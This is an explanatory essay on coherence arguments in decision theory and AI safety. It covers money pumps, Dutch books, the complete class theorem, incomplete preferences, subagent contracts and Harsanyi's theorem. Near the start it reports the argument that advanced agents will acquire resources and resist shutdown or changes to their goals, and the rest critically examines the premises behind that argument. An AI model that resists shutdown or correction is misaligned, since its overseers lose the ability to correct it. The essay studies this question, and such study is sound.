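If the task can never be worth more than 150, though, a penalty of 151 also ensures that the robot never knowingly ignores an instruction. The two designs still differ when the robot is uncertain whether a plan would ignore one. With the finite penalty, it would accept a 1 percent risk of ignoring an instruction for a gain of 2 on the task, whereas with lexical priority it would give up the entire task to reduce that risk by any amount. If every available plan carries a slightly different risk, the value of the task never affects the choice of a robot with lexical priority, so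 such a robot seems unlikely to be useful.

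## What follows from avoiding dominated strategies

An agent that leaves some options unranked doesn't maximize the expected value of any single utility function. Many writers on AI safety have argued that capable agents won't remain like this. Their argument has two premises:

- If no utility function represents an agent as maximizing expected utility, the agent is liable to choose a dominated strategy.
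- Sufficiently advanced artificial agents don't choose dominated strategies.

It follows that the preferences of any sufficiently advanced agent can be represented by a utility function. Writers who make this argument usually add that such agents will tend to acquire resources and to resist attempts to shut them down or change their goals.

Thornley traces the first premise to Steve Omohundro's 2007 paper *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence*. Omohundro claimed to derive von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem "from a lack of vulnerabilities rather than from given axioms". In his 2017 essay *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, Yudkowsky presents the premise as the common lesson of a large family of theorems. But he concedes in a footnote that nothing in the essay is really a coherence theorem, and describes his examples as intuitive arguments that such a theorem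 ought to exist.

Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, argues more cautiously that competition may over time select for agents that behave as if they were maximizing something, because agents with cyclic preferences pay to trade in circles. Reinforcement learning also trains agents on an explicit numerical objective, although they needn't adopt that objective as their own. Exact maximization would take unlimited computing power, which Levine considers a serious drawback of the classical picture.

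### Cycles, switches and bets

Gustafsson's job candidate, whose preferences between three contracts formed a cycle, paid $60 to end up with the contract she started with. Yudkowsky gives a similar example with pizza toppings. In Omohundro's version, which doesn't need a trader, a person who prefers Berkeley to San Francisco, San Jose to Berkeley, and San Francisco to San Jose will waste a lot of time in taxis.

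An agent with foresight can avoid simple pumps like these, but not Gustafsson's version, which charges the fee on the first offer. That version rules out only cyclic preferences, whereas expected utility requires transitive ones. Suppose an agent prefers A to B and B to C but is indifferent between A and C. Starting with C, it pays $1 for B and $1 for A, then accepts C plus $1 in exchange for A. It has C again and is $1 poorer. If it has a preferential gap between A and C instead, it can refuse the last swap.

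Someone could try to exploit the gap by first letting the agent choose between A and C, then offering an agent that took C an upgrade to B for a penny and another to A for a second penny. An agent that foresees the upgrades expects to end up with A minus two pennies if it chooses C, so it chooses A, and would even pay a penny for A at the start. Without the upgrades, it might have taken C for free, so adding options after C makes the agent willing to pay to avoid C. Thornley is inclined to call this irrational, but he points out that the agent never ends up with an outcome it considers worse than another available one.

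Yudkowsky's argument for independence uses the Allais paradox. Most people prefer a sure $1 million to a 90 percent chance of $5 million, but they prefer a 45 percent chance of $5 million to a 50 percent chance of $1 million. The second choice is the same as the first, except that a coin is tossed beforehand and the person gets nothing if it lands heads. Suppose someone with these preferences has a switch that determines which of the first two options she gets if the coin lands tails, and the switch starts on the sure million. Before the toss, she pays a penny to flip the switch. If the coin lands tails, she pays another penny to flip it back. She would have had more money if she had left the switch alone, however the coin landed.

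If she foresees the second flip, she has no reason to pay for the first. But suppose someone offers to flip the switch and lock it for two pennies. She accepts because she expects that she would otherwise flip it back. Yet she could have had the same gamble for one penny by flipping the switch and leaving it alone. A resolute agent, one that makes a plan and keeps to it even if its preferences later favour something else, avoids this loss too.

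Other arguments concern beliefs. A Dutch book is a set of bets that guarantees a loss. Suppose someone gives heads a probability of 0.6 and tails a probability of 0.7. She will trade one apple for a contract that pays 0.8 apples on heads and 0.8 on tails, because she values it at 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 1.04 apples.

Avoiding Dutch books also constrains an agent's conditional probabilities. Suppose she gives rain a probability of 0.6, thunder a probability of 0.7 if it rains, and both together a probability of 0.2, although the product of the first two is 0.42. A bookmaker sells her ten $1 tickets on rain for $6. He also sells her ten $1 tickets on thunder for $7, with the sale cancelled if it stays dry, and buys ten $1 tickets on both from her for $2. He gains $4 if it stays dry and $1 if it rains, with or without thunder.

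Yudkowsky admits that the assumption that people will buy and sell bets at the same price is questionable. He treats Dutch books as shorthand for a longer argument that assumes only that the agent prefers more apples to fewer. Thornley objects that Dutch books constrain degrees of belief, not preferences, so someone with flawless probabilities may still have a preferential gap between a Fabergé egg and a wedding album.

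### The complete class theorem in two states

According to Yudkowsky, the real argument for weighting utilities by probabilities is Abraham Wald's complete class theorem, which he says he can't reduce to a simple demonstration. One can prove the theorem by drawing a line if there are only two states of the world.

Suppose it will either rain or stay dry, and an agent has three plans. The first pays 4 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't, or (4, 0) for short. The others pay (0, 4) and (1, 1). None of the three dominates another. But if the agent tosses a fair coin to choose between the first two, its average payoff is 2 in either state, which is more than the third plan's 1. The third plan is also never the best for an expected-utility maximizer. If rain has probability p, the first two plans have expected payoffs of 4p and 4(1 − p), and at least one of these is 2 or more.

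By mixing its plans, the agent can reach every point in the triangle with corners (4, 0), (0, 4) and (1, 1). The undominated points lie on the edge between (4, 0) and (0, 4), where the payoffs satisfy x + y = 4. Dividing the coefficients of x and y by their sum gives each payoff a weight of ½. With these weights, every point on the edge has an average of 2, and every other point in the triangle has a lower average. So an agent that chooses an undominated mixture acts as if rain had a probability of ½.

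The same proof works for any finite number of plans. Take an undominated mixture m. The points that are better than m in both states form a quadrant above and to the right of m, and the agent can't reach any of them. The points it can reach form a convex set that doesn't overlap the quadrant, so some line through m separates the two. Neither coefficient of the line can be negative, because the line would then cut through the quadrant. Scaled to sum to 1, the coefficients act as probabilities, and no reachable point has a higher weighted average than m. If one weight is 0, tilting the line slightly makes both positive.

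Conversely, a mixture with the highest weighted average for some pair of positive weights can't be dominated, because anything that dominated it would have a higher average. Both weights must be positive. An agent that is certain of rain gives the other state zero weight, so it is indifferent between (4, 0) and (4, 3), although the second dominates the first.

The probabilities needn't be unique. If the third plan paid (3, 3), it would be undominated and would be the best plan for any probability of rain between ¼ and ¾. The theorem also covers policies that depend on observations, such as a weather forecast, because each policy still has one average payoff in each state.

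This proof assumes that each outcome has a single number as its payoff, so the agent's ranking of outcomes is already complete and transitive. According to Thornley, without completeness there are no payoff numbers, so there is no point to draw a line through, and therefore there are no probabilities.

The payoffs must also be numbers that the agent is willing to average. Suppose they are dollars, and $4 is worth only 1.5 times as much to the agent as $1. Tossing a coin between the first two plans then has an expected utility of 0.75 in each state, compared with 1 for the sure dollar. So the payoffs must already be von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, and the theorem supplies only the probabilities of the states. It also requires that the agent can mix its plans and that its choice doesn't affect which state occurs.

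Yudkowsky makes a similar argument about prices. Robert, a hospital administrator, has $100 million and wants to save as many lives as possible. Apart from projects too big for his remaining budget, if his choices don't fit a consistent price per life, he could save more lives by moving money between projects. If he accepts every project that costs less than $500,000 per life and rejects every project that costs more than $600,000, any price in between fits his choices. Yudkowsky extends the argument to the case where Robert values children and old people differently. Unless his choices fit a consistent exchange rate between the two groups, he could save more people in one group without saving fewer in the other.

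The exchange rate is also a supporting line, with groups of patients in place of states, so it too requires that Robert be able to mix his options. Suppose he can fund only one of three programmes, which save four children, four pensioners, or one child and one pensioner. The last programme isn't dominated, since each of the others saves nobody in one of the groups, but no exchange rate makes it the best choice.

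### Choosing where to end up

In *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, John Wentworth and David Lorell prove a coherence theorem that doesn't involve traders or bets. In their model, an agent moves from state to state, each action leads to a known next state, and only the final state has value. They ask which policies are optimal for some assignment of values to the final states. If all final states are equally valuable, every policy is optimal, so they set this case aside. They prove that some policies are optimal only in that case, and they characterize these policies exactly.

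For example, suppose an agent can move between any two rooms in a single step but always stays where it is. If it stays in the kitchen, the kitchen must be at least as valuable as every other room. The same is true of each of the other rooms, so all the rooms must be equally valuable.

In general, one works backwards from the values of the final states to find the best value the agent can still reach from each earlier state. If an optimal policy sometimes chooses X over Y and sometimes Y over X when both are within reach, X and Y must lead to equally valuable final states. If such equalities link all the final states, directly or through a chain, the policy is optimal only if they all have the same value. Otherwise, one can treat each linked group as a single option, order the groups to fit the agent's choices between them, and use each group's position as its value.

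One reader objected that the theorem assumes values for the final states, although coherence theorems are supposed to show that an agent must have such values. The theorem also doesn't show that the remaining policies are self-defeating. Suppose an agent prefers the egg with an extra dollar (A) to the plain egg (A−), but has a gap between each of them and the album (B). Each option is in its own room, and the agent can make at most one move. From A or A− it can go only to B, and from B it can go to either A or A−. If it starts in one of these rooms, it stays there. If it starts in the corridor, which leads only to A and A−, it goes to A.

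If the policy is optimal, A and B must have equal values, because the agent stays in A when B is available and in B when A is available. The same is true of A− and B, so the policy is optimal only in the trivial case where all three values are equal. Yet the agent never ends up in a room it considers worse than another it could have reached.

Wentworth and Lorell would reply that coherence concerns revealed preferences, which can be inferred from choices, and that a system has these whatever other kind it has. They show, in effect, that this agent isn't steering consistently towards any final state. Whether it loses anything depends on whether one accepts that its lack of a preference can be a gap. They also acknowledge that their proof fails if the agent doesn't know which state it is in.

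### Whether any coherence theorems exist

Thornley uses "coherence theorem" for a theorem that proves the first premise of the argument about advanced agents. He finds none among the results that writers on AI safety have cited. The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern, Savage, and Bolker and Jeffrey don't refer to dominated strategies. Cox's theorem and Dutch book arguments concern degrees of belief, and the complete class theorem assumes completeness. He also finds that Omohundro's argument overlooks continuity and completeness, and that overlooking completeness leads Omohundro to mistake the absence of cycles for transitivity.

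Some critics reply that this definition is too narrow. Yudkowsky uses the term for any result showing that an agent that avoids some kind of self-defeating behaviour has a corresponding kind of consistency, which includes the complete class theorem. Levine uses it even more broadly, applying it to von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. Thornley answers that whichever kinds of behaviour and consistency one substitutes into Yudkowsky's definition, the resulting claim is either false or too weak to support the conclusion about advanced agents.

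The missing step matters more than the choice of label. Some defenders of the argument accept that nobody has proved the full claim, but think the many partial results in its favor make a stronger theorem likely. One critic tried to supply the missing step by using money pumps to establish transitivity and completeness, after which the complete class theorem would apply. This works only if money pumps can exploit every agent with incomplete preferences.

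### A money pump for completeness

The philosopher Ruth Chang suggested the basic pump in 1997. An agent has A and can swap it for B, then swap B for A−. It may make both swaps, since it doesn't prefer A to B or B to A−. It then has A−, although it could have kept A.

But the agent's preferences don't require it to accept both swaps. It can keep A, or swap A for B and stop there. Thornley proposes a policy of never choosing an option worse than one already turned down. This rules out the loss, because an agent that has turned down A for B will refuse A−.

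He also argues that an agent can follow this policy without ever acting against its preferences. Suppose the agent turns down A and must then choose between B and C. The policy would force it to act against its preferences only if it ruled out B for being worse than A and left only C, which is worse than B. By transitivity, C would also be worse than A, so an agent that foresaw this choice would have kept A. The argument assumes that the agent's strict preferences are transitive, that it knows which trades are coming, and that it can reason backwards from later choices.

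In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson claims to have compelling pumps for completeness, transitivity and independence, but offers a weaker case for continuity. His pumps for the other axioms assume completeness, so the whole project depends on his argument for that axiom. He appeals to principles of precaution to turn Chang's pump into one that compels the agent. Roughly, an agent should avoid reaching a later choice that could make it worse off and couldn't make it better off, even though it would control that choice. One objection is that the agent can choose well when it gets there. The principle seems reasonable for an agent that can't rely on its later self, but an agent can make its later self reliable by following Thornley's policy.

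*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, which Petersen wrote in 2023, turns this reply into a set of theorems. Petersen distinguishes pumps that force an agent to take a loss from pumps that merely permit it to, and calls an agent invulnerable if it is immune to both. He assumes Suzumura consistency, which is weaker than full transitivity and requires only that no cycle of "at least as good as" contain a strict preference.

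Under his rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, the agent first discards every plan that is worse than another available plan or exactly as good as a discarded one. It then avoids any remaining plan that was worse than an acceptable plan at an earlier stage. At the second choice in Chang's pump, B and A− both pass the first step, but the agent rejects A− because it was worse than A at the first choice. Since the second step only selects among plans that passed the first, it never requires the agent to choose against its preferences.

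Petersen proves results for several ways of making a series of choices:

- A naive agent picks a plan that looks best now and reconsiders it at every step. With this rule, it reaches only outcomes that were acceptable at the start. The result extends to uncertain events if their probabilities don't depend on what the agent plans to do after them.
- A sophisticated agent predicts its own later choices and reasons backwards. Without the comparison to earlier stages, it can still miss an available gain. With the full rule it can't, even if the probabilities do depend on its plans.
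- A resolute agent chooses a plan once and keeps to it, so it avoids dominated plans by construction.

In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), however, Wentworth withdraws his earlier view that an agent with incomplete preferences needn't choose a dominated strategy. He now argues that contracts could complete the agent's preferences to its advantage. Petersen denies that an agent with incomplete preferences must choose a dominated strategy.

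### What the policy costs

An agent that follows Thornley's policy must remember which options it has given up. Suppose two agents with the same preferences both hold B and are offered A−. The one that gave up A must refuse, while the one that started with B may accept. An observer who sees only the current options can't tell whether an agent will refuse.

The agent only has to remember the refused options that aren't worse than another refused option. If it has refused both A and A−, it can forget A−, because anything worse than A− is also worse than A. An agent with many gaps may still accumulate a long list.

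An agent that lacks foresight can also end up with no permitted option. If it swaps A for B, then unexpectedly loses B and has to choose between A− and something even worse, the policy forbids both. Petersen's rule handles this case better, because its first step rules out everything except A−. Thornley later became less confident in assuming that advanced agents will know all their trades in advance, which weakens his defence against pumps for transitivity.

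*Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* makes a broader objection to Gustafsson. An agent with cyclic preferences could also look at the whole decision tree, pick an outcome and stick to it, which would save it from paying to trade around the cycle. But whichever outcome it picked from the cycle, it would prefer another available one. An agent whose preferences are incomplete but not cyclic can pick an outcome without preferring any available alternative.

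Another worry is that the policy might gradually give the agent complete preferences, which Petersen calls trammelling. He compares the agent to a hungry and thirsty mule that can't rank a bale of hay against a bucket of water. Once it starts walking towards one, an observer can predict where it will end up, but the mule still hasn't acquired a preference. For agents that don't know the structure of their choices in advance, he proves that no completion occurs unless new options appear. If they do, the number of mutually unranked options permanently limits how much completion can occur.

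A commenter on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* replied that the proposal merely "frontloads all the trammelling" to the first step. This objection has some force, because the separating-line argument also works with several utilities in place of several states. If an agent has finitely many plans and utilities, knows all the chances and can mix its plans, any plan it considers undominated maximizes the expected value of some weighted sum of its utilities. So within one decision problem, the agent behaves like an expected-utility maximizer.

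But its preferences don't determine which one. The agent with the egg and the album might act on weights that favour A in one problem and weights that favour B in the next. Someone who observed a single run could mistake it for a maximizer, and would then be wrong about what it might do in another.

One critic of Thornley thinks such agents are still so close to expected-utility maximizers that the difference hardly matters. Thornley replies that an agent can have any number of preferential gaps, and that one with many may behave very differently. Neither has shown which kind of agent training is likely to produce. The resources needed for memory might favour complete preferences, but whether they do depends on training and competition, so avoiding dominated strategies doesn't settle it.

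### When any behaviour maximizes something

Rohin Shah objects that even if advanced agents maximize expected utility, we can infer nothing from this alone about how they will behave. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, illustrates the objection with a creature that twitches on the ground. If we assign a utility of 1 to whatever the creature does in each possible history of the world, and 0 to everything else, the creature maximizes expected utility. Likewise, someone who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home hasn't been money-pumped if she wanted to visit Paris. Since any behaviour can be described as maximizing expected utility, and not all behaviour is dangerous, the fact that an agent maximizes expected utility can't by itself imply that it is dangerous.

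Wentworth and Lorell reply that the argument concerns utility over something specific, such as the final state. Every policy is optimal for some set of rewards if earlier steps can also be rewarded, but many policies are optimal only in the trivial case if nothing counts except a distant final state. Without this restriction the theorem would rule out no policy, but the restriction is an added assumption. A critic asked why we should expect a superintelligent system to have such goals, since the theorem doesn't show that it will. Long-term planning or training to use resources efficiently would be evidence for them, but neither follows from consistency alone.

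Grace accepts that any sequence of actions could be coherent, but argues that coherence can still affect behaviour, because it may make some behaviour more likely without ruling any out. Whether an agent is coherent also depends on its preferences and beliefs, not only its actions. She compares two parked cars. In the first, a couple are happily sitting together. In the second, one partner wants to climb a mountain, the other wants to swim in the sea, and neither will give way. The cars look the same from outside, but the second is more likely to drive off once the couple resolve their conflict.

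In another of her examples, an assistant program buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership that includes morning classes, then saves $1 by accepting a restriction to evenings. The user now pays $6 for what may be less access than the original $5 bought. The program has a reason to change if it values gym access and money but weighs them differently in each comparison, though it might have wanted exactly this sequence.

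Grace describes three ways pressure toward coherence could work: the agent might reform itself, its designers or a selection process might make it more coherent, or coherent agents might outcompete incoherent ones. She expects reform to produce a less conflicted version of the original agent rather than a creature that wants to twitch. She thinks the reformed agent would usually pursue goals more effectively because it would waste less effort working against itself.

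One of her examples shows how much this depends on the kind of inconsistency. An agent is indifferent to buying a red ball for anything between ten and fifteen blue balls, and she expects it to settle on a fixed price of about twelve. If the agent buys at fifteen and sells at ten, it loses five blue balls each time and has good reason to change. But if it refuses to sell for less than it paid, it has the kind of gap that Thornley's policy protects, and it would have much less reason to settle on one price.

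Grace doesn't claim to know how strong these pressures are. Humans still make inconsistent choices in the Allais paradox after hundreds of thousands of years. A machine with better means of changing itself might remove its inconsistencies faster, but a system without anything like preferences might not face the internal pressure. Pressure can also come from users. Suppose a program consistently values red balls more on Tuesdays, so it has no internal conflict. If its owner refuses to pay $13 for a red ball and the program then buys one for $15 because it is Tuesday, the owner has a reason to change the program.

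### Representing an agent and describing it

Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, argue that an agent that satisfies the axioms needn't be an expected-utility maximizer in the ordinary sense, just as a cash machine can be represented as a tireless human bank teller without being one. In their main example, Sherlock Holmes suffers a blow to the head and acquires Moriarty's beliefs and desires, but his preferences between actions stay the same. He now wants to put Irene Adler in danger but still acts to keep her safe. Because his preferences haven't changed, a representation theorem assigns him the same probabilities and utilities as before, although they no longer describe his beliefs and desires.

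The same problem affects attempts to use these theorems to justify maximizing expected utility. Suppose drinking a glass of old whisky has the highest expected utility for Jones, given what he believes and wants. If he pours it down the sink, his behaviour may still match that of someone with puritanical values who maximizes expected utility. A theorem that requires only that some utility function represent his preferences therefore gives him no reason to drink the whisky. One would also have to assume that the probabilities and utilities in the representation are Jones's own. According to Meacham and Weisberg, this assumption lacks evidence if it is an empirical claim. If it is a definition, anyone to whom the rule of maximizing expected utility applies follows it automatically.

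Even the probabilities depend partly on the chosen format. Meacham and Weisberg point out that replacing each probability p below 1 with 1/(1 − p) − 2 preserves the order of all the agent's degrees of belief. Probabilities of 0, ½ and ¾ become −1, 0 and 2. A suitable decision rule can use these numbers to produce the same preferences, even though they aren't probabilities.

One could claim only that agents should act as if they maximized expected utility. Meacham and Weisberg reply that this adds nothing to the claim that agents' preferences should satisfy the axioms, so the representation theorem does not help to justify it. The prediction that advanced AI systems will act as if they maximized expected utility faces the same difficulty. "As if" may be enough for an observer who cares only about behaviour, but the theorem gives no reason to expect that a system's preferences will satisfy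 the axioms or stay the same. Holmes has the same preferences before and after the blow, but his desires conflict with his actions only afterwards, and he may resolve the conflict by putting Adler in danger.

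## Agents made of subagents

An agent with preferential gaps can behave like a committee in which every member has a veto, a comparison John Wentworth developed in 2019. The committee swaps one option for another only if no member objects, so when two members want opposite things, it keeps what it has. Each member has an ordinary utility function, and together these functions form a multi-utility representation of the committee's preferences. The members all evaluate the same options, whereas the separable modules discussed earlier each evaluated different attributes.

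Wentworth was thinking of financial markets. Nobody can lead a market through a cycle of trades that leaves it with the same goods and less money, but whether it accepts an outside offer depends on which traders hold the wealth. If a trader who wants mushrooms owns nearly everything, the market may accept an offer of mushrooms that it would refuse if someone else owned the same goods. So no single utility function over the market's total holdings predicts its trades.

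The comparison doesn't show that an agent with gaps in its preferences is made of subagents. A third member whose utility is the sum of the other two would never veto anything they both accept, so nobody can tell from the committee's choices whether the third member exists. An agent may also have gaps because it lacks information.

### A contract about pizza

*Why Not Subagents?*, which Wentworth wrote with David Lorell, argues that the members of such a committee would agree to give up some of their vetoes. In its example, David and John have to share a pizza and value the toppings as follows:

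| | Cheese | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy | Sausage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| David | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| John | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |

John and David start with cheese and get three offers, each of a random topping they don't already have. They swap only if both prefer the new topping. They agree about eight of the ten pairs of toppings, and the other two pairs both include anchovy. John vetoes any swap from mushroom or pepperoni to anchovy, and David vetoes any swap from anchovy to either of them.

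Under the contract, John stops vetoing swaps from mushroom to anchovy, and David stops vetoing swaps from anchovy to pepperoni. An example with two equally likely series of offers shows why both might sign. In the first, the offers are mushroom, anchovy and cheese, and John's veto leaves them with mushroom. In the second, the offers are anchovy, pepperoni and cheese, and David's veto leaves them with anchovy. The contract changes the first result to anchovy and the second to pepperoni, so anchovy is as likely as before, but pepperoni has replaced mushroom.

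The two effects don't always balance so neatly. If each offer is equally likely to be any of the other four toppings, the chances of ending up with each topping, in 64ths, are:

| | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy | Sausage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep their vetoes | 4 | 14 | 9 | 37 |
| Only John gives his up | 1 | 13 | 13 | 37 |
| Both give theirs up | 1 | 19 | 7 | 37 |
| John gives his up, David does so with probability ⅔ | 1 | 17 | 9 | 37 |

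If both give up their vetoes, anchovy becomes less likely, which is bad for David. Wentworth and Lorell therefore let a random draw at the signing decide whether each man gives up his veto. In this example, the chance of anchovy stays at 9/64 if John always gives up his veto and David gives up his with probability ⅔. Then the only change is that a probability of 3/64 moves from mushroom to pepperoni, so each man's expected utility rises by 3/64.

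The general argument applies whenever the group prefers B to A but has a gap between C and each of them, as with the egg and the wedding album, where a small improvement did not close the gap. The contract adds a preference for C over A with one probability and a preference for B over C with another. Raising the first probability makes C more likely and raising the second makes it less likely, so some choice of the two probabilities leaves the chance of C unchanged and moves probability from A to B.

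If there is no such triple, the group's gaps behave like ties. One can sort the options into classes so that the group ranks options from different classes but not options from the same class, and then give each class its own number. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that a group with any other kind of gap has a reason to sign another contract, and that only groups with a utility function have no such reason. They add that if a market has no utility function, someone could earn a fee by arranging the missing contracts.

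### Who would sign it

The contract works only if David and John can enforce it. Once they have swapped mushroom for anchovy, David has what he wanted and would like his other veto back. Two people can go to court, but it isn't clear what would make the parts of a single mind keep such an agreement.

They must also agree about which offers are likely. John's concession is worth nothing to David if David thinks nobody will offer them anchovy while they have mushroom, and David's is worth nothing to John if John thinks nobody will offer them pepperoni while they have anchovy. *Why Not Subagents?* acknowledges this problem and suggests that people with different beliefs could perhaps make up for it with bets or insurance.

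The essay also acknowledges that its traders, oddly, think ahead when they sign the contract but consider only the topping on offer when they trade. If they also thought ahead when trading, they might swap pepperoni for mushroom because they expected to meet vegetarians who would give them sausage for the mushroom. The contract would then have to account for each topping's trading value, which changes as offers run out and the traders learn more.

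Thornley's reply starts from this inconsistency. Suppose pepperoni is available only in exchange for anchovy. A short-sighted committee that has mushroom won't trade it for anchovy, so it never gets the pepperoni. An agent with the same preference gaps that foresees both offers can accept both, because it prefers ending up with pepperoni to keeping mushroom. If it follows the policy of never choosing an option worse than one it has already turned down, it gains what the contract would have given it and keeps its preference gaps. A short-sighted agent misses out on the pepperoni but never learns that it did, so it has no reason to change.

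Something other than the agent could also complete its preferences. *Why Not Subagents?* suggests a designer, evolution, or gradient descent, the usual method of training neural networks. Thornley accepts that this could happen but points out that the argument then no longer shows that advanced agents would complete their own preferences. The designer would also need to know which offers are likely. Suppose a short-sighted agent has to choose between A and B. Half the time, choosing A would lead to an offer of something better than B, and the other half, choosing B would lead to an offer of something better than A. Whichever option the designer makes it prefer, the agent misses an improvement half the time, as it did without that preference.

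An agent in David and John's position could compare whole plans even without knowing which offers are coming. Vetoing every disputed swap gives each utility function an expected value of 207/64, while the randomized contract gives each 210/64, so the rule in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* would discard the vetoing plan at the start. The agent would instead follow some undominated plan, which would maximize a weighted sum of the two utilities, but it might use different weights in its next problem. The contract argument is therefore a good reason to expect far-sighted groups to give up some vetoes, but a weaker reason to expect them to settle permanently on one utility function.

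Even when all the members could gain, they may disagree about how to divide the gains. David and John both gain from any contract in which John gives up his veto and David gives up his with a probability between 5/12 and 1. Within that range, David prefers a lower probability and John a higher one. One commenter on the essay describes two people on a desert island who see a rescue boat with room for only one of them. They could toss a coin for the place, but one may decide to fight for it instead.

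### Harsanyi's theorem

In 1955, the economist John Harsanyi asked what a group's utility function must look like if it has one. His theorem requires that:

- each member's preferences over lotteries satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms
- the group's preferences satisfy them too
- if every member is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the group.

The group's utility is then a weighted sum of its members' utilities, plus a constant. Hänni (2023), in *Harsányi’s Utilitarian Theorem*, gives a short proof for finitely many outcomes, treating each utility function as a list of numbers, one per outcome. If the group's list isn't a weighted sum of the members' lists and a constant list, part of it is at right angles to all of those lists. The probabilities of the outcomes can then be changed slightly, in proportion to this part. They still add up to 1, because a list at right angles to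 the constant list adds up to 0. The change raises the group's expected utility but leaves every member's the same, which the third condition forbids.

With equal weights, the utilities of cheese, mushroom, pepperoni, anchovy and sausage are 0, 3, 5, 4 and 8. This gives the same order as the contract. But the theorem requires more than the right order. Consider these two lotteries:

- cheese with probability ½, pepperoni with probability ¼ and sausage with probability ¼
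- mushroom with probability ¾ and anchovy with probability ¼

Both lotteries have an expected utility of 1.5 for David and 1.75 for John, so each of them is indifferent between the two. If the group numbered the toppings 0, 1, 3, 2 and 4 to match the contract's order, it would value the first lottery at 1.75 and the second at 1.25. With the weighted sum, both are worth 3.25.

A committee that ranks two lotteries only when all its members agree satisfies every condition except completeness. To satisfy completeness, the group must decide how much of a gain in John's utility makes up for a loss in David's. The contract argument is meant to explain why a group would make such decisions, whereas Harsanyi assumes that it already has.

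Hänni suggests applying the theorem to families, countries and the successive selves of one person, but warns that it may not fit every case. A human mind might have preferences that it doesn't hold on behalf of any of its subagents. It would then have a reason to prefer one lottery to another even though every subagent was indifferent between them.

### Weights and fairness

The theorem doesn't determine the weights. Each member's utilities are unique only up to scale and origin, so "equal weights" has no meaning until someone puts their utilities on a common scale, and neither the theorem nor the contract supplies one. On the scales in the table, any weight for John between half and twice David's gives the same order of toppings. If John's weight is lower, anchovy moves above pepperoni, and if it is higher, anchovy falls below mushroom.

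The weights can be negative. A group that maximizes minus the sum of David's and John's utilities is indifferent whenever both of them are, but it always picks cheese. Hänni shows that one can choose weights that are zero or positive if the group also finds a lottery at least as good as another whenever every member does. This still allows every weight to be zero. For every member to have a positive weight, the group must also strictly prefer any lottery that some member strictly prefers and no member considers worse.

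Adding utilities can also conflict with sharing gains evenly. The randomized contract raises each man's expected utility by 3/64. If both men gave up their vetoes for certain, David would gain 1/64 and John 7/64. A group that weights the two men equally would choose the certain option, because its total gain is 8/64 rather than 6/64. The weighted sum for a random draw is an average of the sums for its two possible results, so no choice of weights can make the draw better than both.

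Scott Garrabrant's geometric rationality allows a group to prefer the draw. It multiplies the members' expected utilities, each raised to the power of the member's weight, instead of adding them. If David and John have equal weights and measure their gains in 64ths, relative to what they would get without a contract, the product is 3 × 3 = 9 for the even split and 1 × 7 = 7 if both give up their vetoes. In the best contract of this kind, David gives up his veto with probability 19/24, which makes the gains 2.25 and 4.5 and their product about 10.1. John Nash proposed the same rule for bargaining in 1950.

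This rule doesn't need a common scale, because changing the scale of one member's utilities multiplies every product by the same factor. It does need a zero point for each member, and choosing a different one could change the contract. The rule also violates independence. Petersen notes that this is the axiom Garrabrant rejects, and that some accounts confuse it with the independence of irrelevant alternatives.

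Such a group has to be resolute and stick to the result of the draw. If the draw lets David keep his veto, John is 5/64 worse off than without a contract, and the group, by its own rule, would now prefer to draw again. A group that maximizes a weighted sum doesn't have this problem, because it never needs to randomize.

### When members disagree about the facts

Harsanyi's theorem assumes that everyone knows the probabilities. Suppose the pizzeria offers David and John a sealed box that contains either an anchovy or a pepperoni pizza. David is 90 percent sure it is anchovy, and John is 90 percent sure it is pepperoni. David values the box at 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 2 = 2.9, and John values it at 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8. Both prefer the box to a lottery that gives sausage with a known probability of ⅔ and cheese otherwise, which is worth about 2.67 to each of them.

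But a group with equal weights values anchovy at 4 and pepperoni at 5, so the box is worth at most 5 to it, whatever it believes about the contents. The lottery is worth 5.33, so the group has to prefer the lottery even though both members prefer the box. It can avoid this only if John's weight is more than twice David's or David's is more than five times John's, and even then only if the group has suitable beliefs.

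Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser proved in 1979 that a group can't generally combine beliefs and utilities separately and still respect unanimous preferences, unless it adopts one member's beliefs. Philippe Mongin similarly proved in 1995 that if the members' beliefs and utilities are diverse enough, a group that satisfies Savage's axioms and respects unanimity must adopt one member's preferences.

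One response is that the group needn't respect this kind of agreement, since David and John want the box for incompatible reasons. In 2004, Itzhak Gilboa, Dov Samet and David Schmeidler required a group to follow its members' unanimous preferences only when the members agree about the relevant probabilities. The group can then use a weighted average of its members' beliefs and a weighted sum of their utilities.

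Another response is to respect every unanimous preference between plans and give up a fixed utility function. Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell studied such policies in 2017. The group maximizes a weighted sum of its members' expected utilities, each calculated with that member's own probabilities. As evidence comes in, members who assigned it a higher probability gain influence. If David and John start with equal weights and the box turns out to contain anchovy, the group must act as if David's weight were 0.9/0.1 = 9 times John's. It then ranks anchovy above pepperoni, reversing its original ranking. In effect, the members have bet their influence on who is right. An observer who didn't know about the bet might think the group's values had changed.

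### Pooling probabilities

Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, use a single probability distribution to represent both a subagent's beliefs and its preferences. The subagent's utility for an outcome is the logarithm of the probability it gives that outcome. They justify this by noting that training rewards language models for giving a high log probability to their training text.

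The group adds its members' utilities with positive weights β₁, …, βₙ that sum to 1, then turns the result back into probabilities:

P(o) = P₁(o)^β₁ × … × Pₙ(o)^βₙ / Z

Here Z is the number that makes the probabilities sum to 1. This way of combining distributions is called logarithmic pooling. The group's utility has the form that Harsanyi's theorem requires, but the group draws an outcome at random from P instead of choosing the best one. The members' utilities also have a common scale by definition.

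A member gains from joining if its expected utility is higher under P than under its own distribution. Lee and colleagues ask when every member can gain.

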